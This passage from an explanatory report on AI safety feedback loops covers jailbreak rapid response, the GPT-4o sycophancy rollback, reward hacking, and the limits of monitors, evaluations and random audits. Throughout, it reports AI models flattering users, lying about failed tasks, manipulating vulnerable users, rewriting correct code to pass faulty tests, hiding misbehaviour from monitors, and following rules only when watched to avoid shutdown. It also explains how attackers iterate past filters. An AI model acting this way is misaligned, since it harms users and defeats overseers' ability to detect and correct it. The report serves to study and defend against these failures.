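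METR reached a similar judgement about the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

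The review was relatively light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Earlier, in February and March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. METR is investigating the four break-ins separately, with access to transcripts and staff.

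If risk is low mainly because models have low capability, the conclusion that risk is low will weaken as models improve, even if monitoring stays as good. A developer would then need faster and more complete monitoring to keep risk at the same level.

### Rapid response to new attacks

Retraining is usually the slowest loop, and researchers have tried to shorten it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers look for new jailbreaks and block each one soon after it appears, instead of trying to build a filter that resists every attack from the start. The system used a language model to generate many variations of one observed attack, then used these to retrain a classifier that reads requests. With one example of each kind of attack, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar ones by more than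 15.

The difference between those factors shows how far such a repair generalises. If an attack originally worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold reduction would lower its success rate to 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction would lower it to 3.2%. The method also needs that first example, which an attacker who keeps a technique private, or uses it only a few times, may never supply.

Developers now use the same basic approach on deployed systems, taking examples from bug bounties, automated searches and outside reports such as Amazon's about Fable 5. For the break-ins, Anthropic built and deployed its new blocking classifier within about six weeks of stopping the evaluations.

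Anthropic also added tests for the failure to its pre-release testing, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement, and found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. A 30% rate is still far too high for retraining to replace a check before each action.

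Faster retraining also doesn't shorten the time before detection. Suppose attackers use a new technique 100 times a day, the developer takes 60 days to notice, and retraining takes another five. The attackers use it 6,500 times. Cutting retraining to one day prevents 400 of those uses, while halving the time to detection prevents 3,000. Most of the delay after the police tip also came before detection. Of the 83 days between the tip and Anthropic's announcement that it had turned off live internet access, 72 passed before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

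## When users, attackers and models adapt to the loop

Retraining a classifier on past attacks works best if future attacks resemble them, which depends on why the inputs change. Drift happens for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. An adaptive attacker sees whether the safeguard blocks an attempt and changes the next one accordingly. A model can adapt too, if its behaviour comes to depend on whether it is being monitored.

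A safeguard may have a guarantee against one of these and none against another:

| Source of change | What still holds | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A calibrated error rate, plus an allowance for the size of the shift | The original error rate without that allowance |
| Adaptive attacker | Limits that apply to every input, such as a disconnected network; the average miss rate of a self-adjusting threshold, if the labels are right | An error rate measured on a fixed set of attacks |
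| Model that can tell when it is watched | Limits that apply whatever the model does; detection rates from random audits | Conclusions about unwatched behaviour drawn only from watched behaviour |

Feedback works best against drift, because drift does not react to the correction. A new threshold that suits this week's traffic will probably suit next week's, but an attacker reacts to the new threshold as soon as it blocks something.

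### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose a filter recognises 99 of the 100 possible wordings of a forbidden request. A test on a random sample of wordings would find that 1% get through, but that rate applies only to people who do not learn from refusals. Someone who tries the wordings in turn, dropping each one that the filter refuses, will get through within 100 attempts, and needs about 50 on average. After that, the same wording works every time.

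The attacker has this advantage because the developer moves first. For example, a developer might have to choose between two filters, each of which blocks a different one of two wordings. An attacker who knows which filter is installed uses the wording it doesn't block and always succeeds. If the attacker had to choose a wording first, the developer would always block it. A developer who chooses at random and keeps the choice secret stops the first attempt half the time, but the attacker learns from the result which filter is running.

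Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the published defences they examined had looked strong on fixed tests but failed against attackers who adapted to them. The researchers assume, as is usual in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works. Most users know much less, but one person who works it out can tell everyone else.

Attackers also need feedback to adapt, and the developer controls part of what they can observe. A developer that acts later reveals less about what it detected. Anthropic, for example, does not use Claude's self-assessments to block replies. If the company closes an account a day after the attempt, the attacker learns only that something in that day's traffic led to the closure. This partly makes up for the delay in slow loops.

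### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback can also cause harm without an attacker if the loop measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

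OpenAI trains these updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

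The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. These users were also more likely to return each day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive results from users.

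Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update to all users |
| 26–27 April | It monitored early use, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable |
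| Late on 27 April | It changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect |
| 28 April | It began to restore an earlier model, which took about 24 hours |

The training loop caused the problem because one of its sensors measured approval. The user trial was meant to check training, but it also measured approval, so flattery improved both readings. In the earlier drift example, only an instrument without the same fault could reveal a sensor's error. The expert testers provided such a check, but OpenAI overruled them. Public complaints then provided it within two days.

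The rollback was fast but did not eliminate the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Their investigation found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for all of these cases, and news reports cannot establish that the chatbot caused them. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when user metrics looked good. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. But the commercial pressure towards agreeable answers remained. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer model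 was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Why approval is a biased measurement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this bias directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Eleven AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In three experiments, 2,405 participants considered a personal conflict and either read an AI's responses or chatted with it. The AI was sycophantic for some participants and more critical for others. Those who discussed a real conflict of their own with the sycophantic AI became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted that AI more. Thumbs-up ratings therefore reflect what users prefer, but they can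 rise while the quality of the advice falls.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on such ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's mistake earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another. Then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

Here the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with mistakes 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). Training raises that rate to 40% if β × gap is 1 and to 65% if it is 2. If β × gap is −1, so that corrections are rewarded more, the rate falls to 8%. Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so the general theorem compares the average of e^(β × reward) for agreeing answers with the average for correcting ones. A few agreeing answers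 with very high rewards can therefore raise the rate even if most agreeing answers have low rewards.

The researchers then used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. These results show that the mechanism is common, but they don't establish that it explains the April update, because the researchers did not test OpenAI's reward models.

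Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users could not see when a booking had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. In another, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. A reviewer reading random conversations would find harm in no more than about one in 50. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

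### Loops that raise engagement and harm together

An agent can show the same effect without any training if it keeps revising its work in response to feedback. Pan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with an agent that rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement. Both engagement and toxicity rose over repeated rounds. The researchers called this in-context reward hacking because the model exploits a flawed measure of success using only the text in its context.

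El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they trained two small models to win over simulated audiences. After one kind of training, a Qwen model's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both models had been told to stay truthful. A Llama model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Engagement and harm rise together when false or extreme content is an easy way to win attention, which depends on the model and the audience.

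Feedback can also be wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models programming problems in which the correct answers to two of the tests were swapped. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program. All six models solved fewer problems as the rounds went on, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025. GPT-5 often changed a correct program to pass a faulty test, then changed it back when it was shown a sound test.

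Training on examples of faulty feedback raised one small model's success rate after the last round from 41.4% to 50.5%. But the model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, apparently because it had become less likely to act on correct feedback. The same tradeoff applies to any controller with an unreliable sensor, since giving less weight to the readings protects it from bad ones but makes it slower to use good ones.

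### Training on a monitor's verdict

One remedy for sycophancy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a detector finds that an answer agrees with a mistake. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making sycophancy worse, but they warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful and a monitor catches 90 of them. If training eliminates everything the monitor flags, ten harmful responses remain among 910, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 1.1%. But the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 100%. Now suppose the remaining harmful responses also earn more reward, perhaps because the model is cheating on the task. With a β × gap of 2 in the formula above, their share grows to 7.6%, which undoes most of the improvement, and the monitor still flags none of them.

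Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning can teach it to hide those signs while it continues to misbehave.

In August 2026, Anthropic adapted the new classifier from its cybersecurity evaluations for use in reinforcement learning. If a model lost its reward whenever the classifier blocked an escape attempt, it would earn more reward for escapes the classifier missed, giving it an incentive to evade the classifier. Anthropic says it modified the training version to avoid this, but has not explained how. It also kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until people could review them.

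Developers could leave flagged attempts out of training, so that they earn neither a reward nor a penalty, but harmful attempts that the classifier misses can still earn a reward. Williams and colleagues similarly used AI judges to remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

A developer can also keep a second monitor that has no influence on training, so that its readings remain informative. This separation is easy to break by accident, and Anthropic found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid so that the reasoning stays informative. The separation also weakens if developers keep adjusting the training until the second monitor stops raising alarms, because this selects for whatever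 the monitor misses.

### A model trained only under observation

Training can make behaviour depend on oversight even if the monitor makes no mistakes. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) first gave Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, traits they thought ordinary training might produce. These included a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. None of the training examples showed the model behaving differently when watched.

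The researchers then used reinforcement learning in three simulated workplaces where a company rule conflicted with helping the customer. In one, the rule required a sales agent to push an expensive plan on people who needed only the free one. A file the agent could read showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Every training session was monitored, and the reward depended on the quality of the work and on following the rule. An agent that always followed the rule would therefore receive the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

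Before this training, the model followed the rule 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when not, depending on the workplace. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. The model often wrote in its reasoning that breaking the rule under observation could get it taken out of service, which would stop it from helping future users.

The result depended heavily on the traits. A comparison model without them showed no such gap in two of the three workplaces after the same reinforcement learning. The experiment worked fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models, and the behaviour did not carry over to a separate test of self-preservation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often released models behave this way, but much better evidence about the training loop, which had no measurement that could distinguish the two kinds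 of agent.

A model does not have to reason about oversight to behave better in tests than in deployment. Training might link good conduct to cues that appear only in tests. The test results would look the same whether or not the model reasons about oversight.

### The argument that no monitor can give a guarantee

The general argument has four premises:

1. A model's behaviour can depend on any cue in its context.
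2. Some cues reveal whether a monitor is watching, and the model can recognise them.
3. The model has a trained habit, or a reason, to behave worse when nobody is watching.
4. The developer's only evidence is what the model does while a monitor is watching.

If the first, second and fourth conditions hold, a safe model and a model that also meets the third can produce identical readings. No analysis of those readings can tell the two models apart, just as a speed sensor cannot distinguish two cars travelling at the same speed in different places. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reaches this conclusion about pre-release safety tests.

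The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is good evidence for the second. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. In the experiments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The third premise is the least certain. When studies changed how aware a model was of being tested, the effects on its behaviour varied in size and direction, and some studies found almost no effect.

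Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the argument. Suppose a cue triggers unsafe behaviour, and it appears in a share ε of test cases but a larger share δ of real ones. After m random tests, any method of estimating the real risk from the model's outputs will, for some possible model, be wrong on average by at least:

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

L is how much more harmful the model is with the cue than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If L is 1 and the cue appears in one of every 100,000 test cases but half of real cases, then the average error after 10,000 tests is at least 11 percentage points. The developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the cue at least once. The bound is for the worst case and is not an estimate of how many real models have such a trigger.

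One reply is that current models are not capable enough to satisfy the second premise fully. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is watching, but it wrongly thinks so in 5% of watched cases. Over 100 watched opportunities, the chance that it misbehaves while watched at least once is 99.4%. This reply becomes weaker as models improve, as does METR's judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. A cautious model could also misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was watching, which would make it harder to catch but would also make it pass up many chances to do harm.

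Another reply is that the fourth premise is wrong, because developers can measure more than behaviour. A probe on a model's activations might detect that the model has recognised a test or is about to do something harmful, even if the output looks normal. Srivastava proves that developers can use such a probe to estimate the real risk from samples of real use. If the probe identifies the hidden state correctly 90% of the time, whether the trigger is present or absent, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If it is right only 60% of the time, the number rises to almost a million. Developers also have to know how accurate the probe is, which is difficult when the only confirmed examples come from models that researchers deliberately altered.

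### What random audits catch

A developer can also make the second premise false by waiting until the model has acted and then choosing at random which actions to check. No cue can tip off the model while it is acting, because nobody has chosen which actions to check yet.

If the auditor checks a share p of actions and the model commits n violations, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

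| Violations | Chance of catching at least one, 2% checked | Chance of catching at least one, 0.2% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

Anthropic's monitor sampled some internal traffic at the second rate in August 2026. An audit that checks 2% of actions is likely to catch a model that breaks the rules habitually, but it will almost certainly miss one that breaks them only once.

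These figures hold even if the model knows about the audits, but they require complete records, truly random selection and an auditor able to recognise any violation in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 78% of violations, the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls from 87% to 79%. No such audit would have covered an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log.

The prospect of an audit might also deter a model that weighs consequences, but only slightly at this rate. With a 2% chance of detection, a single violation is worth the risk unless the penalty is at least 49 times the gain. Nobody knows how to set a penalty of a given size for a language model, so deterrence is a much weaker basis for a guarantee than detection.

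To catch a single serious violation, the developer has to check every action that could be one. If one action in 500 is irreversible, the developer can check all of those before they run and a random 2% of the rest afterwards, and still review only about 2.2% of all actions. But the software that sorts the actions must recognise the irreversible ones, even when the model has described them as something else.
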